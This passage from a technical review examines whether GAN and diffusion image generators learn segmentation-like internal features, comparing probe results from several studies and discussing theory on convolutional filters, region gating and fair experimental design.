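With α = 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared units, so the shared fraction falls by 60%. The study included no GANs, but its controls would be easy to apply to them.

### Features from six training tasks

Probes can compare whole layers instead of single units. Tritrong and colleagues trained their convolutional probe, which needs few labelled images, on features from StyleGAN2 and from networks trained for five other tasks. One of these networks is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Another, the jigsaw network, predicts how nine shuffled pieces of an image fit together. The other three colourise a face image, map its edges, or smooth it while preserving its edges.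 The table gives the weighted IoU on ten face classes, in per cent.

| Task | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating faces (StyleGAN2) | 77.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Edge detection | 48.9 | 67.2 | 70.3 |
| Colourisation | 49.1 | 55.5 | 66.1 |
| Autoencoding (VAE) | 51.6 | 58.4 | 65.5 |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 41.6 | 54.9 | 60.4 |
| Edge-preserving smoothing | 29.2 | 45.3 | 54.5 |

StyleGAN2's features did better with one label than any of the others did with ten. The errors also fit what each task requires. A nose is the same colour as the cheek beside it, so colourisation doesn't require separating them, and the colourisation network's features didn't show the edge of the nose. The jigsaw features located the parts of the face but gave poor outlines.

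The smoothing network is a useful rough baseline because it can smooth images using local edges. Its features still reached 54.5% with ten labels. Much of that score may come from the fixed layout of portraits and the large area of each face that the convolutional reader covers. Both could also have raised StyleGAN2's score.

The 15-point gap between StyleGAN2 and edge detection can't be attributed to the task alone, because the networks also differ in architecture and training data. StyleGAN2 learned from 70,000 sharp FFHQ portraits, and the others from 160,000 CelebA images. Human labels may also have influenced some of the other networks indirectly, since a pretrained edge detector supplied the edge maps and the VAE's training compared images using VGG19, an image-classification network.

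Adversarial training doesn't explain the gap either, because the networks for edges, colour and smoothing are built with Pix2Pix, which is also a conditional GAN. Those networks receive a picture that already shows where the parts of the face are, whereas StyleGAN2 has to produce the whole face from a latent code. This may be why StyleGAN2's features distinguish parts better. Tritrong and colleagues did not include a classifier trained on labels, so we can't tell from the table whether one would do better or worse.

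### GAN, diffusion and self-supervised features

Baranchuk and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training the self-supervised networks on the same photographs as the diffusion model and using the same ensemble of small single-pixel classifiers for every set of features. SwAV learns to group different crops of the same photograph together, and MAE learns to fill in hidden patches. The table gives mIoU in per cent, with the number of classes in brackets.

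| Method | Bedrooms (28) | Faces (34) | Cats (15) | Horses (21) | CelebA faces (19) | ADE20K bedrooms (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, inverted photographs | 13.9 | 51.7 | 21.4 | 17.7 | 51.5 | 11.1 |
| DatasetGAN | 31.3 | 57.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | – | – |
| DatasetDDPM | 47.9 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 60.8 | – | – |
| SwAV | 42.4 | 56.9 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 30.6 |
| MAE | 45.0 | 58.8 | 52.4 | 63.4 | 57.8 | 31.7 |
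| Diffusion model, photographs | 49.4 | 59.1 | 53.7 | 65.0 | 59.9 | 34.6 |

The first four test sets have 20 or 30 photographs each, and the last two have 500 and 650. Diffusion features have the highest average on all six, but their lead over MAE is as little as 0.3 points on one set of faces, much less than the variation between runs.

The low scores in the first row are mainly due to inversion. DatasetDDPM gives a better comparison between GANs and diffusion models, because it follows the DatasetGAN method with a diffusion model in place of the GAN. The GAN scores one point higher on faces, which is within the variation between runs, but the diffusion model leads by 11 points on cats, 15 on horses and nearly 17 on bedrooms.

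This pattern suggests that StyleGAN2's features are competitive where its images are good and less so on more varied subjects. As with the chest scans, though, unrealistic images could lower the scores even if the features are good. Scoring each feature reader on new hand-labelled images from its own generator would separate these two explanations.

The diffusion version that takes photographs as input scores 1.5 to 6.1 points higher than DatasetDDPM, which gives an idea of how much direct access to photographs helps. It adds some noise to a photograph and runs the denoising network on the result. A GAN generator cannot take a photograph as input. The denoising network analyses an image and then redraws it, with connections that carry the results of the analysis to the later layers. Because it does some of what a classifier does, its success is weaker evidence than a GAN generator's about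 what drawing alone requires.

Segmentation information appears in similar places in diffusion models and GANs. Baranchuk and colleagues tested each of the 18 blocks in a diffusion model's decoder separately and found the middle ones most informative. Coarser blocks worked better for large objects and finer ones for small objects. Features from the earliest denoising steps, when the picture is still mostly noise, were of little use.

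SwAV isn't trained to produce images, and it scores lower than MAE and the diffusion model on every test set, so learning to reconstruct pixels may help with segmentation. But SwAV also used a different architecture from MAE, and three networks are too few to be sure. As in Tritrong and colleagues' experiment, the table has no features from a classifier trained on labels. The final network in both dataset methods comes closest because it starts from ImageNet-trained weights, but it learns from the masks and isn't a source of features.

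### Image and video generators against specialists in 2026

Recent comparisons mostly use diffusion models or commercial generators with undisclosed designs. Many also test what a generator can draw on request instead of examining its features. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) gave general-purpose generators a photograph and asked for an image in which a described object was white and everything else black. The table gives the average IoU per image, in per cent, for the best generator and the best specialist system tested on the same samples.

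| Test | Best generator | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Objects described directly (RefCOCO) | 70.7 | 79.4 |
| Objects that need reasoning to identify (ReasonSeg) | 70.3 | 62.5 |
| Paintings (DRAM) | 82.5 | 75.5 |
| Manga (Manga109) | 55.9 | 18.0 |

The specialist with the highest RefCOCO score had trained on that benchmark, and the next best reached 76.1%. Google's Nano Banana models had the four best generator scores. The specialists were generally more accurate on depth, but Qwen-Edit, whose training included depth examples, beat them on two of the four datasets.

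These results show that some generators can use what they have learned about objects to produce masks without further training. Failures are less informative, because a network may separate objects internally and still respond incorrectly to the prompt. Seedream-4.5 produced no usable masks, and GPT-Image-2 improved from 24.6% to 52.5% on a sample of images when the prompt specified a white-on-black mask. Success is also hard to attribute to learning to generate images, since the companies don't disclose whether their training data included masks.

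Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Models are Generalist Multi-Task Dense Predictors*, used features from Wan2.1, a video diffusion model with 14 billion parameters, and kept its original weights frozen. The table compares it with ViT-L, a vision transformer with about 300 million parameters, which they trained fully for the task. Scores are mIoU in per cent.

| Network | PASCAL-Context | NYUD-v2 (indoor scenes) | Cityscapes |
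|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 81.6 | 56.8 | – |
| Best earlier method | 84.0 | 63.2 | 87.5 |
| Wan2.1, baseline | 60.4 | 58.5 | 79.3 |
| Wan2.1, adapted | 84.6 | 63.3 | 88.9 |

On PASCAL-Context, the baseline adds about 8 million trainable weights to Wan2.1 and scores 21 points below ViT-L. The adapted version adds 270 million and outperforms every other method. Those weights include low-rank adapters inside the generator, so the adapted version changes the features as well as reading them. Its score therefore measures how useful Wan2.1 is as a starting point, while the baseline score is closer to measuring what is already accessible in Wan2.1's features. The ranking also depends on the dataset, since even the baseline beats ViT-L on indoor scenes.

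How a generator learns also affects its features. In *Orbis 2*, Mittal, Mousakhan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict driving video and tested their features with linear probes for segmentation and depth. The standard method trains the model to predict the next frame from clean past frames. Both probes performed better when the model was instead trained to restore all the frames after a different amount of noise was added to each. The network and the data were the same, so features can differ considerably between generators with the same design.

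In *OpenDepth*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two diffusion models for depth on the same 59,000 examples and compared them. One had originally been trained to generate images from text, and the other to edit existing images. The editing model preserved the shape of a scene better in bad weather or blur, and its features changed less when the input was degraded. This fits the idea that the original task shapes the features, because an editor has to keep the layout while changing the appearance. But the two models also differ in architecture and original training data, and using the same depth examples doesn't correct for those differences.

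*Diffuse2Seg* compares its label-free training with that of UnSAM, an earlier system. With 100 labelled images each, Diffuse2Seg recovered 93.5% of a fully supervised model's average recall and UnSAM recovered 90.7%. With 5,000, Diffuse2Seg matched the supervised model.

### A medical classifier built on StyleGAN codes

One of the few recent comparisons that involve a GAN comes from medical imaging. In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that first predicts concepts a doctor would recognise, then bases its diagnosis only on those concepts. Most such models take their features from a classifier, but Fang and colleagues trained a StyleGAN and an encoder that converts each image into a w+ code, from which linear layers predict the concepts.

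The table gives the average F1 score for the concepts, as a percentage. F1 combines the share of predicted concepts that are correct with the share of true concepts that the model finds.

| Images | StyleGAN codes | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 7 concepts | 63 | 63 |
| Chest X-rays, 14 concepts | 39 | 39 |

StyleGAN codes also gave better predictions on skin lesions than codes from a diffusion autoencoder. So a GAN's representation can support recognition about as well as a classifier's, at least on these two tasks.

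Fang and colleagues argue that generative features are "information-complete" and so keep rare signs of disease that a classifier might discard. The scores don't establish this, because the classifier-based models did just as well. The StyleGAN code is also complete only if it reproduces the image exactly, and an encoder can miss a small lesion just as inversion can miss an earring. The encoder's training also used a fixed recognition network such as VGG to compare images, so its codes partly reflect the features a classifier relies on.

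A w+ code has no positions, so the linear layers can't show where a concept appears in the image. To locate it, Fang and colleagues shift the code towards or away from the concept by several amounts, generate the resulting images, and mark the pixels that change repeatedly. The marked areas look more precise than those from other methods, but the evidence is example pictures. The skin dataset includes hand-marked regions for the concepts, so Fang and colleagues could have computed an IoU.

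### What a fair comparison would hold equal

No study described here compares a GAN with a label-trained classifier under matched conditions. The simplest way to match the data would be to train both on the same photographs of several kinds of room, giving the room names only to the classifier. The two networks should have a similar number of parameters, and the probe should read feature maps of the same sizes from each, with the same number of features per pixel, since a longer vector gives a probe more information.

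The probe should be linear and learn from the same hand-labelled images for both networks. Neither network should start from ImageNet weights or use a pretrained classifier in its loss, because either would introduce additional human labels. An untrained copy of each network and a baseline that uses only position would show how much of the probe's score comes from the network's training.

Equal access to real images is the hardest condition to meet. A classifier computes its features directly from a photograph, whereas a GAN needs inversion. The GAN has the advantage on generated images, because the exact features that produced them are available and the images may differ from those the classifier was trained on. An experimenter could test both networks on both kinds of image. If the GAN did better on generated images and worse on photographs, inversion or the classifier's lack of training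 on generated images could explain the difference. If one network did better on both, that would be much stronger evidence that its features are better.

The GAN's own discriminator would make a convenient third network. It takes images as input, and in Progressive GAN it has nearly the same layers as the generator in reverse order. It is trained on the same photographs as the generator and on generated images, so both kinds of test image would resemble its training data. It learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, which requires no labels for rooms or objects and lets it discard anything that doesn't help with that task. If a linear probe could segment images as well from the discriminator's features as from the generator's, the need to draw every pixel would be a poor explanation for why the generator's features encode segmentations.

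## Theory: why a generator might need a map of regions

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of a feature map, so one can argue that a generator needs something like a segmentation before it can draw a coherent image.

### The same filters everywhere

If x is a layer's input, its output at position p is

$$y(p) = \varphi\Big(b + \sum_{d} W_d\, x(p+d)\Big)$$

where d runs over the 3×3 neighbourhood. The weights W, the constant b and the nonlinear function φ don't depend on p. If two positions have identical surroundings, they get identical outputs. So if the finished image shows hair in one place and sky in another, the features leading to those places must already have differed in the earlier maps.

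StyleGAN's feature maps have to carry the layout of each image because its other inputs can't supply it. The styles are uniform across each map and the noise is independent at each pixel, so neither can mark out a connected region such as hair. Padding and the learned constants provide positional information, but this is the same in every image.

*Semantic Image Synthesis with Spatially-Adaptive Normalization* (Park et al., 2019) shows what happens when a generator loses this information. The paper studies GANs that turn a segmentation mask into a photograph. One of them, pix2pixHD, convolves the mask and then normalises each unit's activation map to mean zero. If an all-grass mask gives a unit the value 3 at every position and an all-sky mask gives it 7, subtracting the mean leaves zeros in both cases. In the paper's experiment, pix2pixHD produced identical images from two uniform masks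 with different labels.

A mask with two regions loses less. If half the positions have the value 3 and half have 7, normalisation turns them into −1 and 1, and the boundary remains. Park and colleagues' method, SPADE, uses the mask to set a separate scale and shift at every position after each normalisation. On the varied photographs of COCO-Stuff, a segmentation network recovered the input mask from SPADE's images with an mIoU of 35.2%, compared with 31.9% when the generator received the mask as extra input features. On Cityscapes the scores were 62.3% and 61.1%.

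All these generators receive a mask, so the results don't show that an unconditional generator creates one. The argument from shared filters also requires only that hair and sky have different features, not that two patches of hair have anything in common. A shared code for hair would be efficient, because the same filters could then draw hair wherever the code appeared, but that doesn't guarantee that training finds this solution.

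### From layout to texture

Information about regions also has to pass from layer to layer. *Generative Fields* (He, Henderson and Pugeault, 2025) calculates how much of a 256×256 StyleGAN2 image one position in a feature map can affect. The area is up to 251 pixels wide for a position in an 8×8 map, 59 for a 32×32 map and 11 for a 128×128 map. These limits follow from the filter sizes and upsampling steps, and the area actually affected may be smaller.

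By the 128×128 map, the two sides of a head of hair 100 pixels wide can no longer affect the same pixel. Both sides still have to become hair, so earlier layers must have encoded that both are hair and passed this information on.

The early features in StyleGAN2 mark regions without fixing their final colours. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, new codes in the later layers changed the colours but not the layout. The early layers therefore can't be passing on the layout only as a small, blurred picture, brown where the hair will be and blue where the sky will be, for later layers to sharpen. A generator that worked that way would need no separate code for regions.

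### A gate that uses a linear region feature

A simple calculation shows why a linear code for regions would be convenient. It is an illustration and doesn't come from a trained generator. Let t be a texture signal between 0 and k, and let s be 1 inside the region and 0 outside:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(t + k\,s - k)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With t = 3 and k = 5, the output is 3 + 5 − 5 = 3 inside the region and ReLU(3 + 0 − 5) = ReLU(−2) = 0 outside it, so the texture appears only inside the region. If s is 0.8 near a boundary, the output falls to 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 and the texture becomes fainter. The gate fails for textures stronger than k. With t = 7, the output outside the region is 7 + 0 − 5 = 2, so some of the texture leaks through.

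If t and s are both weighted sums of the incoming features, one convolution can compute everything inside the brackets. A nonlinear code takes more work. Suppose the region consists of the positions where exactly one of two units, u₁ and u₂, is on. No weighted sum f of the two units, even with a constant added, can equal s, because such a sum always satisfies

$$f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1)$$

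and here the left side would have to be 0 and the right side 2. An extra layer solves the problem by computing s = ReLU(u₁ − u₂) + ReLU(u₂ − u₁). A linear code therefore saves a layer, but a generator with more than a dozen layers can probably spare one. A linear region feature is sufficient for the gate, and nothing in the calculation forces training to produce it.

Progressive GAN and StyleGAN also use a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero. The output outside the region would then be −0.4, so a single gate would weaken the texture there but not eliminate it.

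Something close to this gate does work in trained networks that receive a mask. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Semantic Image Synthesis via Class-Adaptive Normalization*, noticed that SPADE's scales and shifts are nearly constant within each class, except near boundaries. They replaced the network that computes them with a table holding one scale γ and one shift β per class for each unit:

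$$y = \gamma_c\,\hat{x} + \beta_c$$

Here c is the class at that position and x̂ is the normalised feature. If γ is 1 for every class and β is 0 for hair and −5 for everything else, applying ReLU gives the gate above. Tan and colleagues report that their images are comparable in quality to SPADE's. In a generator for ADE20K scenes, their table adds 4.6% to the number of parameters, while SPADE adds 39%.

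*Semantic Bottleneck Scene Generation* (Azadi, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) tests whether an explicit map helps when nobody supplies one at generation time. One GAN generates the map, a segmentation mask, from random numbers, and a second turns it into a photograph. The table compares this system's FID (lower is better) with that of an ordinary Progressive GAN.

| Photographs | Training images | Progressive GAN | Two stages, trained separately | Two stages, then trained together |
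|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes | 3,000 | 92.6 | 83.2 | 65.5 |
| Street scenes | 23,000 | 63.9 | 71.1 | 63.0 |
| Indoor scenes | 4,377 | 104.8 | 91.8 | 85.3 |

The explicit map helps a great deal when there are few training photographs, but hardly at all with 23,000 street scenes. An ordinary generator may learn its own substitute for the map when it has enough photographs, which would explain the difference. But the two systems also use different networks to draw their images, and the two-stage system learns from masks that the Progressive GAN never receives. In the larger street dataset, a segmentation network produced the fine masks for 20,000 of the training images, which could have limited the masks' benefit.

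### What the proofs assume

There appears to be no proof that an unconditional GAN must encode regions linearly. The available proofs concern other models, and often another kind of linearity. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes linear separability, which probes test, from a stronger property in which changing a concept from a to b always moves the features along the same vector:

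$$f(x') - f(x) = \alpha\, v_{a \to b}$$

Suppose two hair pixels have the features (1, 0) and (1, 4), which become (0, 3) and (0, 1) when the hair turns to skin. The first feature separates the classes perfectly, but the changes are (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), which point in different directions. Xu and Zheng's linear probe scores are therefore evidence that the classes are separable, but they don't establish whether changing hair to skin shifts the features in the same direction at every pixel.

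Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, prove a result about linear structure in text-to-image diffusion models. It concerns the score, which gives the direction in which to change an image to make it more probable for a given prompt. Suppose an image y splits into a part that depends only on concept z, a part that depends only on concept w, and a remainder that depends on neither. The log probability then becomes a sum:

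$$\log p(y \mid z, w) = \log p(y_z \mid z) + \log p(y_w \mid w) + c(y)$$

The score is the gradient of this sum. Subtracting the score of a reference prompt removes c(y) and leaves one term for each concept. Each concept therefore has its own subspace, and a concept with L possible values needs at most L − 1 dimensions at any given image.

The proof assumes that the model has learned the true distribution and that the image splits this way. Wang and colleagues give sex and species as a counterexample to the second assumption, since antlers mark a male deer but not a male human, and their method for editing concepts failed in this case. Objects in a scene may often violate that assumption because one object hides part of another. The result also describes only the network's output for a whole image, not the intermediate features at a pixel.

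*Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) proves that a diffusion model's estimate of the clean image changes almost linearly under small changes to the noisy image, and that only a few directions of change have much effect. The proof assumes that the images come from a mixture of low-rank Gaussian distributions. Moving the noisy image along those few directions edits the result, but the directions need not correspond to classes of pixels.

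Proofs about networks that don't generate images are even harder to apply to GAN generators. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) covers networks that turn images into vectors and must recognise new combinations of concepts. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) derives linear structure from the way a language model matches the log-odds of its training data, under assumptions about that data. A language model compares its features with a vector for each possible next word, but a GAN generator has no such output, and its loss contains no probabilities for hair or sky.

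### Four accounts of what the regions are

Even if a generator's features do mark regions, they could do so in several ways, and different generators or layers may use different ones.

The generator's features might encode **object categories**, with features for "table" or "lamp" wherever one appears. In GAN Dissection, Bau and colleagues argue that the varied tables that activate one unit have nothing obvious in common except being tables. But the tables all come from dining rooms, so the unit might respond to a flat surface in the lower half of the picture. A linear probe can find lamps and paintings in different parts of a bedroom, which is better evidence for categories.

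If the features encoded **dense correspondence**, they would record where each pixel lies on an object of a known kind. Zhang and colleagues point out that moving gradually between two latent codes gives realistic images throughout, and infer that the generator has aligned objects and their parts. This is weak evidence, because training also pushes the generator to make realistic images from the codes in between, whether or not it aligns anything. Tritrong and colleagues provide stronger evidence by transferring arbitrary shapes between faces.

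A generator might also use **layers**, drawing a background and placing objects over it. In *Emergence of Object Segmentation in Perturbed Generative Models*, Bielski and Favaro (2019) built a GAN this way on purpose. It produces a background B, a foreground F and a mask m, and combines them after moving the foreground and its mask by a random distance Δ:

$$\hat{x}(p) = \big(1 - m(p+\Delta)\big)\,B(p) + m(p+\Delta)\,F(p+\Delta)$$

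The discriminator receives only the combined image. Without the shift, the generator could draw the same complete picture in both layers, and any mask would work. The shift makes a mask that cuts a car in half produce a visible break. Extra loss terms keep the mask from being empty and push its values towards 0 or 1.

Bielski and Favaro trained several versions on 64×64 images of cars and compared the masks with those of a segmentation network.

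| Version | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard, with shifts up to 12.5% of the image width | 68.5 |
| No shift | 3.9 |
| Shifts up to 25% | 14.4 |
| One network for both layers | 55.0 |
| Standard, plus random changes to the background's contrast | 76.5 |
| A mask that covers the whole image, for comparison | 44.0 |

These results show that a generator can learn to draw a car and its background in separate layers without labels. But the version trained without shifts suggests that realism alone doesn't lead to layers. It still drew recognisable cars, which the segmentation network detected in about two thirds of its images, but they were often in the background layer and its mask hardly overlapped them. If a GAN built with separate layers needs shifts to use them properly, there is little reason to expect an ordinary GAN to invent them. Layering didn't improve the images either. At 128×128,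 the FID was 30.9, worse than the 21.7 of an ordinary StyleGAN, although requiring images to look realistic after random shifts also made training harder.

Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues looked for something similar in ordinary GANs. They report that it is hard to find a change to the latent code that alters some pixels and leaves the others exactly the same. A generator with cleanly separated layers should allow such changes, unless its latent code mixes the controls for both layers.

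Finally, the features might **group pixels by texture and position** without representing objects. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues note that pixels of one dog have related colours, while the dog and its background vary more independently. To reproduce these correlations, a generator must encode which pixels belong together, but it doesn't have to encode that they form a dog.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, show how much can be generated from texture and position alone. Their formula has no learned features. At each denoising step, it compares the patch around every pixel with patches from the training images and moves the pixel's value towards those at the centres of the best matches. With 3×3 patches and a training set of one black and one white image, the formula can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has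 the majority colour of its own patch, so two training images yield an enormous number of new ones.

Given the same starting noise, the formula closely predicted the images that small convolutional diffusion models produced. The median r², where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-matching network on each of four datasets. Position also mattered. Removing the zero padding at the borders made generated digits look more like textures, and one network's faces fitted the theory better when patches could come only from the same position in the training portraits.

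This shows that a network can draw recognisable faces without anything like a category for noses. But the faces were only 32×32 pixels, and a diffusion model can store its layout in the half-finished image between steps. A GAN has no such image and must keep the layout in its features. The theory also fitted less well (a median r² of 0.77) when the diffusion model included attention, which lets distant positions exchange information. That model often produced a coherent object where the theory predicted a jumble of patches.

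Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *What matters for Representation Alignment* that grouping can matter more for image generation than recognition does. They trained diffusion models with an extra loss that pulls their internal features towards those of an existing image encoder, and compared 27 encoders. For each encoder, they measured how much more similar its features are for nearby image patches than for distant ones. The absolute correlation between this contrast and the FID of the generated images was 0.85, compared with only 0.26 for the encoder's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs.

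An experiment with the DINOv2 encoder supports the same conclusion. Singh and colleagues mixed a summary of the whole image into every patch's features, which raised classification accuracy from 70.7% to 78.5% but worsened the FID from 19.2 to 25.4. Even SIFT and HOG, hand-designed descriptions of local edges, improved training somewhat. However, ImageNet accuracy measures whether features identify the whole photograph, not whether they label each pixel. Features that help when supplied from outside may also differ from those a GAN develops by itself.

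The following observations would help to separate the four accounts.

| Accounts | Observation |
|---|---|
| Categories or correspondence | Can a single-pixel reader transfer a shape that cuts across one part? It can't if the whole part has the same features. |
| Categories or layers | Do the features at a chair's pixels also reveal the wall behind it? Only layers predict this. |
| Categories or grouping | Does a probe trained on plain sofas also find patterned ones in new positions? Categories predict that it does. |
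| Correspondence or layers | Do unrelated foreground objects, such as birds and cars, share a feature that their backgrounds lack? Layers predict that they do. |
| Correspondence or grouping | Do the features match the same point on an evenly coloured cheek after the head moves? Correspondence predicts that they do. |
| Layers or grouping | Do the features separate a green bird from green leaves? Layers predict that they do, while grouping by texture would merge them. |

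### Objects a generator leaves out

The argument from coherence applies only to what the generator draws. An image of a church can be realistic without people in it, so a generator can leave out people, who are difficult to draw.

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau and colleagues measured these omissions by running a segmentation network with 336 object classes on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 photographs. They recorded how many pixels each class covered in every image, then compared the means μ and covariances Σ of these counts for generated (g) and training (t) images:

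$$\mathrm{FSD} = \|\mu_g - \mu_t\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big)$$

For bedrooms, this Fréchet Segmentation Distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, an older GAN, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two separate samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.6, so even StyleGAN's score is well above sampling noise. StyleGAN generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. Progressive GAN left out many cushions, carpets and lamps as well.

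Bau and colleagues' inversions of individual photographs can show whether an object is missing or just badly drawn, which averages can't. The reconstructions showed plausible scenes with the missing objects left out or replaced by something more familiar, not distorted versions of them. A bedroom generator, for example, turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

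Rarity doesn't fully explain the omissions. People are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator left out people more. Bau and colleagues leave the reason open.

In Zhang and colleagues' annotation work for DatasetGAN, the annotator marked an average of 37.8 objects in a generated bedroom and 47.8 in a real one. The generated bedrooms were only 256×256 pixels and the photographs were larger, so some of the difference may come from objects too small to recognise. Generated birds and cats also had fewer marked parts than real ones (13.7 against 17 for birds and 23.6 against 27.4 for cats), but generated heads had slightly more (58 against 55).

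### Separate objects of the same class

A class map gives every chair the same label. Chairs that stand apart still form separate regions and can be counted, but two overlapping chairs merge into one region. A linear probe for classes can't reveal whether the generator distinguishes the two. Bielski and Favaro's layered GAN has the same limitation, since two cars in one picture would share the single foreground layer.

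To draw two overlapping chairs, a generator needs an edge between them. Its features could encode that edge without recording which pixels belong to which chair. GANs that start from a mask work roughly this way. Where a dataset marks individual objects, pix2pixHD, SPADE and Tan and colleagues' method all take an additional map that is 1 along the objects' edges and 0 elsewhere, and doesn't number the objects.

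A generator can also draw convincing parts without representing how many there should be. Kamb and Ganguli's diffusion models produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and their formula predicted the same mistakes. In the late denoising steps, each pixel depends on a neighbourhood less than about five pixels wide, so a leg can start to form in one part of the image without information about how many legs there are elsewhere. A GAN's coarse layers cover the whole image and could determine the number of legs early, but they could do this through the layout alone, without a separate variable for each leg.

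One could test whether a generator's features distinguish objects of the same class by training a classifier on pairs of pixels. Given the features at two "pillow" pixels, for example, the classifier would predict whether they lie on the same pillow. The same-pillow and different-pillow pairs should be equally far apart, and a second classifier that receives only colours and coordinates should serve as a baseline. If the first classifier did clearly better than the second on touching pillows, the generator's features would contain information about individual objects that a class map leaves out.
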